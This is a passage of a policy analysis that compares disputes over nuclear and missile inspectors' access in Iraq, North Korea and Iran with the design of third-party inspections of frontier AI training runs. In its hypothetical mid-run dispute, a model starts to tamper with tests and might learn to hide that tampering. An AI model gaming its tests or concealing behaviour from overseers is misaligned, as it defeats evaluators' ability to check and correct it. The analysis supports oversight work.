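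The IAEA argued that military objects could not exempt a site from inspection when there was evidence of nuclear waste. In April it also offered to consider ways of protecting military secrets at both sites. North Korea could have covered its equipment while inspectors took samples from below the floor, but it refused to discuss a special inspection. This suggests it was more worried about the samples than about its military secrets, but doesn't prove it, because North Korea also rejected the agency's right to inspect the sites at all.

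Withdrawal from the NPT requires three months' notice. WISE International reports that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. Its 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but postponed the dispute over past production. When North Korea revived its withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice.

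In May 1994, North Korean technicians removed about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor and dumped them haphazardly into baskets. According to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*, this made it impossible to test how much plutonium the country had produced. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Parchin and the end of Additional Protocol access in Iran

Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran. Iran let IAEA inspectors visit parts of it twice in 2005, and they found no sign of nuclear activity. The agency later received intelligence that Iran had installed a chamber in a building elsewhere in the complex for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. In early 2012, the agency asked to see the building. Iran refused, arguing that its safeguards agreement did not cover a military site without nuclear material. The agency did not request a special inspection, the power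 it had tried to use in North Korea. Satellite images over the next few years showed demolition, soil removal and new asphalt.

Iran gave limited access in September 2015, two months after reaching a nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. Iranian technicians took samples under IAEA monitoring, and the agency's head walked through an empty building. The IAEA concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of what the building was for, and that work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify anything there. Its Board closed the file that December with the building's purpose still unresolved, at a time when governments wanted the deal to go ahead.

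In 2003 Iran signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights, but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again, under the nuclear deal, from January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol. Because Iran had accepted the wider rights only provisionally, it could end them without leaving any treaty.

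According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency has made no visits under the protocol since then. It has also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It therefore can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material. Iran still let inspectors visit its declared enrichment plants after 2021, so the agency knew how much uranium those plants produced but not how many centrifuges Iran might have put elsewhere.

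### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran's foreign ministry attributes the alleged non-compliance to the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)), but the Board's finding came before them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) also links the finding to the loss of access after the strikes and dates it to June 2026, but the IAEA's reports date it a year earlier.

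The IAEA itself decided to stop inspections when the bombing began, and it withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then enacted a law on 2 July suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a counterproposal by Iran that would have made inspectors seek permission for access they had by right. They would have had to request access to undamaged facilities case by case. For bombed facilities, Iran would first have submitted a report and then negotiated over cooperation.

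Iran also rejected two experienced inspectors who had taken some pages describing the interior of the Fordow enrichment plant back to Vienna after a visit in May 2025. The IAEA returned the pages 12 days after the inspection and expressed regret, but maintained that nothing in them compromised the plant's security. Iran called the removal a breach of the agreement. The mistake might once have been settled with an apology, but it became more serious after foreign aircraft bombed the plant.

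A new agreement, signed in Cairo on 9 September 2025, set out procedures for all of Iran's declared facilities. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the IAEA (2025). On 20 November, the IAEA's Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day.

The agency's requests in early 2026 focused on two places in Isfahan. The first was a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared, but the IAEA did not know exactly where it was. The second was a tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and satellite images showed regular traffic at its entrance. Iran replied that both places had come under illegal attack. Another American and Israeli attack on 28 February stopped inspections again.

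In June, the two sides in the war signed a 14-point memorandum, and the IAEA expected to resume inspections (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). The agency's chief, Rafael Grossi, said the deal required access, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

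In September, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Council had imposed sanctions after a similar referral in 2006, but Russia and China opposed this one and can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

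By late November 2026, Iran still had not opened the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the Board the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* says this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but it had not done so for 17 months.

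Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says the strikes made safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible", and that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief argues the agency can't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. Western governments answer that no technical obstacle remains.

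The danger from unexploded bombs or damaged tunnels may be real, but it can't explain the lack of access to undamaged sites. Of the 13 declared facilities that escaped damage in June 2025, three are units at Bushehr. According to its June 2026 report, the IAEA had no recent access to the other ten, which include research reactors and a waste store. Iran could reply that any of them might be bombed next, but that objection concerns the threat of war, which inspectors can't remove. In November, the agency proposed "incremental steps" that might let inspectors return gradually, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

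### A refusal that the INF Treaty survived

The INF Treaty entitled American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk to X-ray canisters to check that they did not contain banned SS-20 missiles. In March 1990, soon after the X-ray equipment arrived, the two sides disagreed about how to operate it. Soviet officials moved missiles out of the plant before the Americans could image them, because they wanted to limit how much the images revealed about the SS-25, a missile the treaty allowed. The United States protested, the two governments agreed on operating procedures, and monitoring continued until the inspection rights expired in 2001.

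This was a clear refusal of access, but the dispute was over one machine, and the inspectors could still measure railcars and open some canisters. Both governments wanted the treaty to work, and because Soviet inspectors were at the plant in Utah, each could expect the other to copy any restriction it imposed.

### Access without peace in Iraq, 2002–2003

In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. It entitled a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, to immediate access everywhere, including presidential sites, and to private interviews with anyone it chose. Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq had opened every site his inspectors had asked to see, promptly in all but one case. The inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left on 18 March.

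Iraq also handed over the Air Force document it had withheld in 1998. The document indicated that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared 19,500, so the inspectors had to ask what had happened to the other 6,500. With better access they had a more precise question, but entering more buildings was unlikely to answer it unless the bombs or further records were there.

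Blix said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, having decided that Iraq was not cooperating enough and still had banned weapons. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The inspectors had been searching effectively, but the governments that went to war did not accept their failure to find weapons as evidence that Iraq had none.

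### What the disputes were about

The table sorts the eleven refusals and restrictions by what the parties contested. "Main" marks the central issue and "also" a secondary one. Some cases could reasonably go in another column, because a government's stated reason may not be its real one.

| Dispute | Whether the site was covered | Who was on the team, or how many | Which records inspectors could obtain or make | Delay | Consequences of refusal |
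|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, car park, 1991 | – | Also | Main | – | – |
| Iraq, Agriculture Ministry, 1992 | Main | Also | – | Also | – |
| Iraq, sensitive sites, 1996 | Also | Also | – | Main | – |
| Iraq, American inspectors, 1997 | – | Main | – | – | – |
| Iraq, presidential sites, 1997–98 | Main | – | – | – | – |
| Iraq, Ba'ath headquarters and documents, 1998 | – | Also | Main | – | Also |
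| North Korea, waste sites, 1993 | Main | – | – | – | Also |
| Iran, Parchin, 2012–15 | Main | – | – | Also | – |
| Iran, Additional Protocol, 2021 | Main | – | – | – | – |
| Iran, after the strikes, 2025–26 | – | Also | Also | Main | Also |
| Soviet Union, Votkinsk, 1990 | – | – | Main | – | – |

The most common main issue, in five of the eleven disputes, was whether inspectors' access rights covered the site. Clearer wording would have helped in some of them. Iran had an arguable case over Parchin, and North Korea's agreement required its consent before inspectors could visit undeclared sites. But the Security Council had given UNSCOM access to every site in Iraq, and Iraq later invented the categories of "sensitive" and "presidential" sites. Similarly, even if an agreement on AI training gave inspectors access to every data centre, a firm could invent a category of "core research" clusters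 after signing.

Delays in access did the most damage to evidence. Iran had more than three years to alter the site at Parchin, and guards in Baghdad could tamper with evidence in the time inspectors spent waiting at a gate. The Ekéus rules failed because they made inspectors wait without giving them control of the site's contents. A similar rule for a training cluster would have to let the inspector secure a copy of the records before any negotiation began.

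Disputes over who served on the inspection team kept recurring in Iraq because replacing individuals could not remove the underlying suspicion. Inspectors looking for undeclared sites need leads, and the best leads often come from the inspected state's enemies. North Korea objected to satellite images from a third party for the same reason. Inspectors who use such information appear to be working for whoever supplied it, but without it they can look only where the inspected party sends them. Even loyal inspectors can bring back details that help an enemy choose targets.

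The penalties for refusing inspectors entry shaped what happened after a refusal, though they were never the main issue during one. In Iraq in 1998, one report of non-cooperation was enough for the United States and Britain to start bombing, a penalty so severe that diplomats argued over whether the incidents deserved it. Iran was threatened with a Security Council referral that two vetoes had made almost harmless, so it had little reason to restore access. Inspectors in both cases lacked a proportionate response to being refused entry to a single building.

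### Cause or occasion

To judge whether a dispute over access caused inspections to break down or only triggered the breakdown, one can ask whether they would have lasted if the state had opened the disputed site. Access comes closest to being the cause in North Korea. Samples from two known places could have settled a specific question, and North Korea announced its withdrawal after the Board had ordered it to allow the sampling. But opening the sites might not have kept the inspections going, because the samples could have exposed a secret stock of plutonium, and what North Korea was probably hiding mattered more than the rules on access.

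Iraq's refusal to admit UNSCOM inspectors to the Ba'ath headquarters in 1998 was mostly the trigger for a breakdown that had deeper causes. UNSCOM and Iraq had been fighting over missing records for seven years, and even a successful visit would have left eleven of UNSCOM's twelve document requests unanswered. Iraq also had less and less reason to cooperate. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that disarmament alone should not end sanctions, although the Security Council's resolution had promised that it would end the ban on oil exports. Air strikes had already been threatened, so almost any serious refusal could have led to them.

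The reasons inspectors lost access in Iran changed over time. At Parchin, the dispute was about access itself. In 2021, Iran withdrew access mainly in response to sanctions, so no concession about a particular site would have restored it. In 2025, war forced the inspectors out before Iran's suspension law did, and Iran has since bargained over their return. The attacks caused the present interruption, but they did not cause the earlier disputes over undeclared sites, and they do not prevent Iran from opening an undamaged research reactor to inspectors.

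The Soviet Union refused access that the INF Treaty guaranteed, but the treaty survived because both governments still wanted what it gave them. Iraq granted nearly all the access that inspectors requested in 2002–03, and the United States still invaded because it did not believe that the results could show Iraq was disarmed. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the balance of power differed greatly between them. They do suggest that before the parties argue over access to a particular place, they need to agree on what inspectors would have to find, or fail to find, to verify a claim, and on what the inspected side gains if the claim is verified.

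## Whether an intermediary can settle disputes over access

When an inspector and the inspected party cannot agree on access, they may turn to a third party, or intermediary. The term covers four different jobs.

- A mediator helps the two sides reach an agreement but can't impose one.
- An arbiter hears both sides and gives a ruling that they have promised, or have a legal duty, to follow.
- An observer accompanies a visit and reports whether both sides kept to the rules.
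- A trusted party examines secret material and tells the inspector only the answer to an agreed question.

Suppose inspectors pick a reinforcement learning environment at random and the firm won't show it to them. If both sides would accept a smaller inspection team but neither wants to offer it first, a mediator can suggest it. If they disagree about whether "all training environments" includes one that the firm rents from a supplier, an arbiter can decide what their agreement means. An observer is suited to complaints about conduct, such as inspectors copying irrelevant files or the firm's staff keeping them waiting at the door. If the firm says the environment contains a secret, a trusted party can try to cheat in it and report only whether the scoring program rewarded the attempt.

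The wrong kind of intermediary may not solve the problem, and can leave inspectors worse off. An observer cannot help a team that is refused entry. An arbiter's ruling that the agreement covers the environment does not protect the secret inside it. A mediator looks for terms that both sides will accept, so inspectors who already have a clear right to enter may end up with less access than that right gave them.

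A trusted party answers only the question it receives, while an inspector with a security clearance can follow up on anything that looks odd. Software can do part of the trusted party's job. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on a test in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That method protects the evaluator's secrets from the firm, but an inspection would mostly need to protect the firm's secrets from the inspector, and on far more data than a benchmark contains.

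An intermediary is neutral if neither side alone can appoint or dismiss them. Neutrality matters most for arbiters and trusted parties, because one side has to accept a decision it dislikes or an answer it can't check. A mediator can be useful without being neutral, since either side can reject the mediator's proposals.

### Annan's memorandum with Iraq

By February 1998, Iraq had closed its presidential sites to inspectors, and the United States and Britain were threatening air strikes. Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, on 23 February. The memorandum restated Iraq's obligation to give inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", but set special procedures for eight named sites. Annan would create a Special Group of UNSCOM and IAEA experts and senior diplomats, led by a commissioner he appointed. UNSCOM's chairman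 would still send the group's report to the Security Council, but through Annan. UNSCOM's existing rules still applied everywhere else in Iraq.

Annan acted as a mediator, and nobody in the arrangement could rule on a dispute. The diplomats were observers who were there to see that both sides followed the procedures, and they had no power to stop a search.

The group, led by the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, visited all eight sites in late March and early April. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, headed the experts and reported that Iraq had extensively emptied the buildings, and that the sites outside Baghdad held no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had been preparing for air strikes, which was plausible given the threats. Whatever the reason, inspectors could map the buildings but could not find out what Iraq had kept there. The two sides also disagreed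 about how long the inspectors' right to return would last.

On 5 August, 163 days after the signing, Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM's disarmament work. Butler had just declined to certify that Iraq had disarmed. The memorandum had settled who could enter the palaces and how, but the August dispute was mainly about the missing records and the end of sanctions. Annan had promised only to bring Iraq's concerns about sanctions to the full attention of the Security Council.

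The memorandum opened eight previously closed sites and helped delay the bombing until December. In return, Iraq received a special procedure for places that the Council had already entitled UNSCOM to enter at will. This rewarded Iraq for ending a violation, which is a poor incentive for the next dispute.

The memorandum probably weakened the inspectors' authority somewhat, though this is hard to judge. They kept their legal powers, and Butler publicly accepted the arrangement at the time. But it gave Iraq a second UN office to deal with whenever it disliked the first. By July, Iraq would discuss the Air Force document only in front of Annan's envoy, so the intermediary meant to ease access had become a condition for it. The memorandum probably did not cause the collapse that followed, because Iraq had withheld documents for years before there was any envoy.

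### The ministry search of 1992 and the Cairo agreement

Rolf Ekéus, who ran UNSCOM, settled the 1992 standoff at the Agriculture Ministry directly with Iraq's ambassador to the UN in New York, without an outside mediator. They agreed that the team would give up its members from the countries that had fought Iraq. It accepted no companions, unlike the 1998 inspectors, who kept their experts but accepted companions.

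That concession did little harm to a single search, because a Swedish or Russian expert can recognise a missile file as well as an American one, and UNSCOM remained in charge. Over several years it may have done more harm, because it suggested that Iraq could bargain over inspectors' nationality, as it tried to do again with UNSCOM's American staff in 1997. The compromise also came too late to protect any evidence removed from the ministry during the six days when nobody was watching it.

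Egypt mediated the Cairo agreement of September 2025, which Rafael Grossi of the IAEA and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed in the Egyptian foreign minister's presence. Grossi was a party to the dispute, since his inspectors wanted access.

The two sides did not publish the text, and they described it differently. Grossi told the IAEA's Board that it covered all of Iran's facilities and included reports on the bombed ones. Araghchi said that it gave inspectors no immediate access beyond the Bushehr power plant and that further talks would settle the rest. Such ambiguity can help a mediator get both sides to sign, and inspectors returned to many undamaged sites that autumn. But as far as is publicly known, the agreement named nobody to decide which reading was right, and Egypt had no power to enforce either. Iran ended the agreement after 72 days.

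### Bodies that treaties set up in advance

Some treaties set up a body in advance to handle disputes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, vote to stop the inspection because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected may not take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them decline to stop it.

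Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, an inspection would need the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. If states were evenly divided over a suspicion, inspectors could therefore enter a chemical plant but not a suspected test site.

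The chemical weapons Council rules only on a narrow question. It does not decide whether the suspicion is correct or which rooms the inspected state may close, which is partly why 12 hours could be enough. Under the Convention, the accusing state may also send an observer if the inspected state agrees. After the inspection, the Council considers whether a violation took place and whether the accuser abused its right. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs. The Council has never had to apply these limits to a real request, and its members are governments that have allies to protect.

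The United States and the Soviet Union handled disputes over their arms treaties through joint commissions, without an arbiter. Equal delegations met in private and could make decisions only if both agreed. The Standing Consultative Commission, founded in 1972, dealt with a Soviet complaint that American shelters over missile silos hid the silos from satellites. The United States said the shelters protected workers and fresh concrete from the weather, but it later cut their size by about half. This settled the matter without either side having to admit a violation in public. The INF Treaty and the later START treaties had similar commissions.

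A joint commission can do nothing if one side stays away. In August 2022, Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty's commission was due to meet that November, but Russia called the meeting off. The United States then accused Russia of breaching the treaty both by refusing inspections and by refusing to meet to discuss them.

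### Special masters and corporate monitors

A dispute between an inspector and a private firm can end up before a judge, who has powers that no joint commission has. American federal courts may appoint a special master, often a lawyer or retired judge, to take on work that a judge can't do well or quickly enough. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure bars anyone whose ties to a party would disqualify a judge from serving as a master, unless the parties consent and the court approves. The parties normally have 21 days to object to the master's findings, and the judge usually decides disputed facts and law afresh.

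A special master can serve as the intermediary. In 2018, federal agents seized millions of files from Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. Barbara Jones, a retired judge, reviewed them as special master to keep legally privileged material from prosecutors. In about four months, she found only a few thousand privileged items, and prosecutors received the rest. A special master with technical staff could sort a firm's internal messages in the same way, giving inspectors those about a training run and withholding legal advice.

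A corporate monitor stays with a company for months or years to check that it has reformed after breaking the law. The company usually pays, but the monitor works under an agreement with prosecutors or a court order. The US Justice Department's 2008 guidance says that a monitor is not an agent of the company or the government. The company may reject a monitor's recommendation, but the government must be told.

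A monitor is mainly an inspector and needs someone else to settle disputes about access. After a court found that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, Judge Denise Cote appointed Michael Bromwich as monitor in October 2013. Apple objected to his fees and to his requests to interview senior executives and directors. Cote ruled for Bromwich in January 2014. In February, an appeals court let him continue but made clear that he could demand only documents and interviews relevant to his task. Apple did not want a monitor and could not end the arrangement by refusing, but it did obtain a limit on his powers that Bromwich would have had little reason to offer.

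Courts have also ordered an AI developer to hand over records. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in copyright cases brought by news organisations and authors. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

These procedures are neutral and enforceable, but slow. The Apple dispute took nearly four months from the monitor's appointment to the appeals court's ruling, and it took about two months for the order on ChatGPT conversations to be upheld over OpenAI's objection. A 90-day training run could start and finish during the first dispute and be two-thirds complete by the end of the second. A court also needs a legal claim to act on. An evaluator could sue a developer for breach of contract, but only over access that the contract promises.

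### Who decides in OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI included "oversight and dispute resolution" among its November 2026 protocols for embedded assessments. Transluce has published the steps for its own pilot. A disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can raise it with the committee directly.

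OpenAI decides whether to grant a request for more access. Transluce's terms include no provision for the committee to overrule the company and no deadline for any step. They mention no mediator, arbiter or trusted party from outside OpenAI and the Foundation that controls it. OpenAI also approves the members of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

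The committee does not qualify as a neutral arbiter, because it is part of OpenAI and Transluce has no say in who sits on it. It is separate from the managers who refuse access requests, however, and Transluce calls it an independent oversight body. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release.

The overlap between the two boards adds to the problem. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that campaigns against the way OpenAI is run, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee when OpenAI restructured in 2025, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The website's grades for OpenAI are opinions, but anyone can check the overlap by comparing the two boards' lists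 of directors.

OpenAI's directors do, however, have a legal duty to consider only its mission, and not profit, when they make decisions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), another campaign group, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions OpenAI made when it restructured. It is unclear how far the duty would help an assessor who was refused a checkpoint. Before the committee saw the dispute, OpenAI would choose whether to treat it as a safety matter, because the assessor wanted to check the model for dangerous behaviour, or as a commercial matter, because the checkpoint contains a valuable secret.

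UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo Research merely because the data could be unfavourable. An arbiter could apply that rule, but Apollo would find it hard to enforce alone, since it would have to show why OpenAI had withheld data Apollo had not seen. Disputes about scope also seem likely, because Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, and a suspicious checkpoint might come from a run just outside them.

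The main remedy in both agreements is publicity. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not give the company under investigation the final say on much of its content. OpenAI does have that say, but the agreements are still better than no disclosure because OpenAI can't hide its refusals from the public.

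### Escalation to a board or a government

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, describe four options for an evaluator who finds a serious problem.

1. The evaluator reports to the developer, with no agreed procedure for what happens next.
2. The report goes to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.
3. Serious or unresolved concerns go on to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
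4. In exceptional cases, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body.

METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March seems to have used the first option. METR found one bug that had left some of Anthropic's agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours later. This shows that an informal arrangement can work well when both sides want the same problem fixed, but it is little evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had refused METR a document.

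A senior employee can get a quick answer from a reluctant team, but may want to play down a finding that would be expensive to act on. A board has more authority, but it needs enough independence to use it and a clear rule about which concerns it has to hear. Charnock and colleagues do not work out what should trigger an escalation. They do say that an evaluator who visits only occasionally may not learn until the next visit that the developer did nothing about a concern.

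Only the fourth option takes the dispute outside the company. A government body may be able to demand records, order repairs and arbitrate with binding rulings, if the law gives it those powers. Charnock and colleagues suggest reserving this option for cases such as possible crimes or imminent threats to safety. They expect it to be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, since a developer could avoid the risk by not inviting evaluators. They also want agreements to preserve evaluators' right to blow the whistle, with exceptions to their duty of confidentiality.

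These routes are for findings, but disputes over access usually begin before anyone has found anything. An evaluator who can't see a checkpoint can't show that it poses an imminent threat. One could close this gap by treating a refusal of access as a serious concern in itself whenever it prevents the evaluator from answering an agreed question. The board would then have to hear the dispute even if nobody had found anything wrong.

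### When an intermediary helps

The cases suggest that an intermediary can settle a dispute over access if both sides want the arrangement to last, if they disagree about scope or secrecy, and if refusal has bad consequences. Each condition needs some qualification.

The missile-silo shelters support the first condition, and Russia's absence from the New START commission shows what happens without it. Two sides that both want an agreement to last may still need an intermediary, because each fears that conceding first will look weak, or because one can't prove its point without revealing a secret. Apple's monitor shows that the condition isn't always necessary. Apple wanted the monitorship to end, but a judge could still settle the dispute because she could punish disobedience. A strong enough arbiter can therefore make up for one side's lack of goodwill. Embedded assessments have no such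 arbiter, so they depend on the developer continuing to want them.

The second condition holds because disputes about scope and secrecy can be settled in ways that benefit both sides. An arbiter can settle what a vague clause means for all later visits, and a trusted third party can check a claim without revealing the secret. But if the firm is refusing access because the evidence would show that it broke its promise, no procedure can satisfy both sides. Kofi Annan was able to negotiate terms for inspecting Iraq's presidential palaces, but those terms could not make Iraq hand over records it wanted to hide.

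An inspector can't tell from outside whether a firm is refusing access to protect its secrets or to hide a violation. Offering to have a trusted intermediary run the test helps distinguish the two. A firm that only wants to protect its architecture loses little by letting a vetted expert run the test on its premises, while a firm hiding a violation would lose as much as if the inspector ran it. If the firm rejects every proposed expert and procedure, it is less likely that it only wants to protect its secrets, though it may sincerely distrust them all.

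Annan said after his trip to Baghdad that diplomacy achieves more when it is "backed up by firmness and force". Similarly, China agreed in 2022 to let American regulators inspect Chinese companies' auditors after the United States threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges.

The penalty must also depend on the refusal, because it works best if the inspected party can still avoid it by granting access. Iran had warned that it would consider the Cairo agreement void if UN sanctions returned. European governments judged that Iran had not met their conditions, which included renewed inspections, and the sanctions returned less than three weeks after the signing. Iran might have ended the agreement anyway, but once the sanctions were in place, it had less to lose by doing so.

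OpenAI's agreements partly meet all three conditions. The company has said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Most of the likely disputes concern scope or secrecy. The consequences of refusing access are small and delayed. A public report would mention the refusal, and an assessor might be more reluctant next time.

### A checkpoint refused in mid-run

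A dispute in the middle of a training run is harder to settle, because the side that benefits from delay can win without persuading anyone. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 90 days, suppose a monitor reports on day 40 that the model has started to tamper with tests. The inspector asks to examine that day's checkpoint, including the model's internal activity, and the firm refuses because this would reveal the model's architecture.

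Even a ruling entirely in the inspector's favour could come too late. Suppose the firm's contact person takes two days to consider the dispute, its executives take five and a board committee takes fourteen. In those 21 days, the run performs another 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly a quarter of its total. The firm may have deleted the disputed checkpoint by then to save space. Later training may also have taught the model to hide its tampering, in which case a newer checkpoint would be a poor substitute.

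The firm could easily prevent part of the damage by handing over the checkpoint's hash as soon as the inspector makes the request and sealing a copy of the checkpoint, together with the data, environments and transcripts from that stretch of training. At 7 terabytes, the checkpoint fits on a single hard drive, so the firm can't reasonably object to the expense. The copy stays in the firm's building, which protects the secret. If the inspector only wants to know whether training had rewarded tampering up to day 40, they can still find out after a three-week dispute.

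If the inspector needs the disputed evidence to advise on whether the run should continue, the agreement must do more than preserve that evidence. It must also specify whether the run continues or pauses during the dispute. If the run continues, the firm benefits from each day the dispute lasts. If it pauses, the idle hardware costs the firm about $2.05 million a day, or $43 million over 21 days, and an inspector could use that cost as leverage to obtain material the agreement doesn't cover.

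A short deadline makes either rule tolerable. In 12 hours, a run allowed to continue would advance by about half a percent, while stopping it would cost about $1 million. To rule that quickly, an arbiter would have to ask only whether the request is abusive or clearly outside the agreement, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If it is neither, a trusted party could load the sealed checkpoint on the firm's own computers, run the inspector's tests and report the results. Both sides would have to choose and vet the arbiter and the trusted party before the run began, since finding an acceptable expert could easily take more than 12 hours.

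The firm could still ignore the ruling. A contract could fine the firm for each day it refuses access, and if the firm rents its chips, the cloud operator could agree to suspend the run, but none of the November agreements is known to include either provision. Under terms like Transluce's, the inspector could raise the refusal with the committee and describe it in the final report. A firm racing a competitor might accept that criticism to finish the run.

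## How inspecting a firm differs from inspecting a state

If a statute entitled an inspector to a disputed checkpoint, a judge could order the developer to hand it over and fine the developer for each day of delay. No one can compel a state in that way, which is partly why Iraq, North Korea and Iran could keep inspectors out of disputed sites. The table compares inspections of firms and states on six points.

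| | Firm | State |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right | A contract or a statute | A treaty that the state has accepted, or a Security Council resolution |
| Protection against search | Constitutional rights, which courts enforce | Sovereignty, which the state can limit by consent |
| Means of compulsion | Fines, court orders, loss of a licence or of supplies | Sanctions, loss of trade or aid, military force |
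| Ability to hide or move activity | Can send a job abroad in minutes, but depends on suppliers that keep their own records | Controls its territory, police and customs, but cannot relocate |
| Rivals who gain from leaks | Competitors that could copy a method | Hostile governments that could choose targets |
| Staff | Can resign, join a competitor and sometimes report violations with legal protection | May face prison for speaking and have to flee abroad |

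In the United States, an agency needs authority from Congress before it can demand entry. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that Congress should pass a new law for AI rather than leave agencies to apply old ones broadly. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect explicit authority for decisions of great economic or political importance.

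Governments can pressure a firm even when they have no right to inspect it. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary the American government's pre-release review of models is, given that export controls were later applied to Anthropic's latest frontier model. Such pressure can produce access quickly, but it depends on officials' discretion and gives inspectors no lasting right of access.

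Firms find it harder than states to hide a large data centre. *Certified Safe* (2024) considers undeclared large training runs perhaps the least worrying form of evasion, partly because few data centres could host one and American law already required those to report their locations. That argument is weaker now because the requirement came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A government can still demand records from a firm's landlord, chip supplier and power company, whereas a state with a secret data centre can order all three not to disclose it.

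A firm hiding a training run is usually at greater risk of exposure by its staff than a state is. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. An engineer who runs the cluster scheduler might know more about a secret run, but would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. By contrast, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, had to flee to Jordan in 1995 before he could speak freely to UN inspectors, and he died in a gun battle days after returning home in 1996.

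### Entering business premises in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It would restrict a federal inspector, and probably a private auditor searching at the government's direction. It doesn't restrict METR or Apollo Research when they work at OpenAI by agreement.

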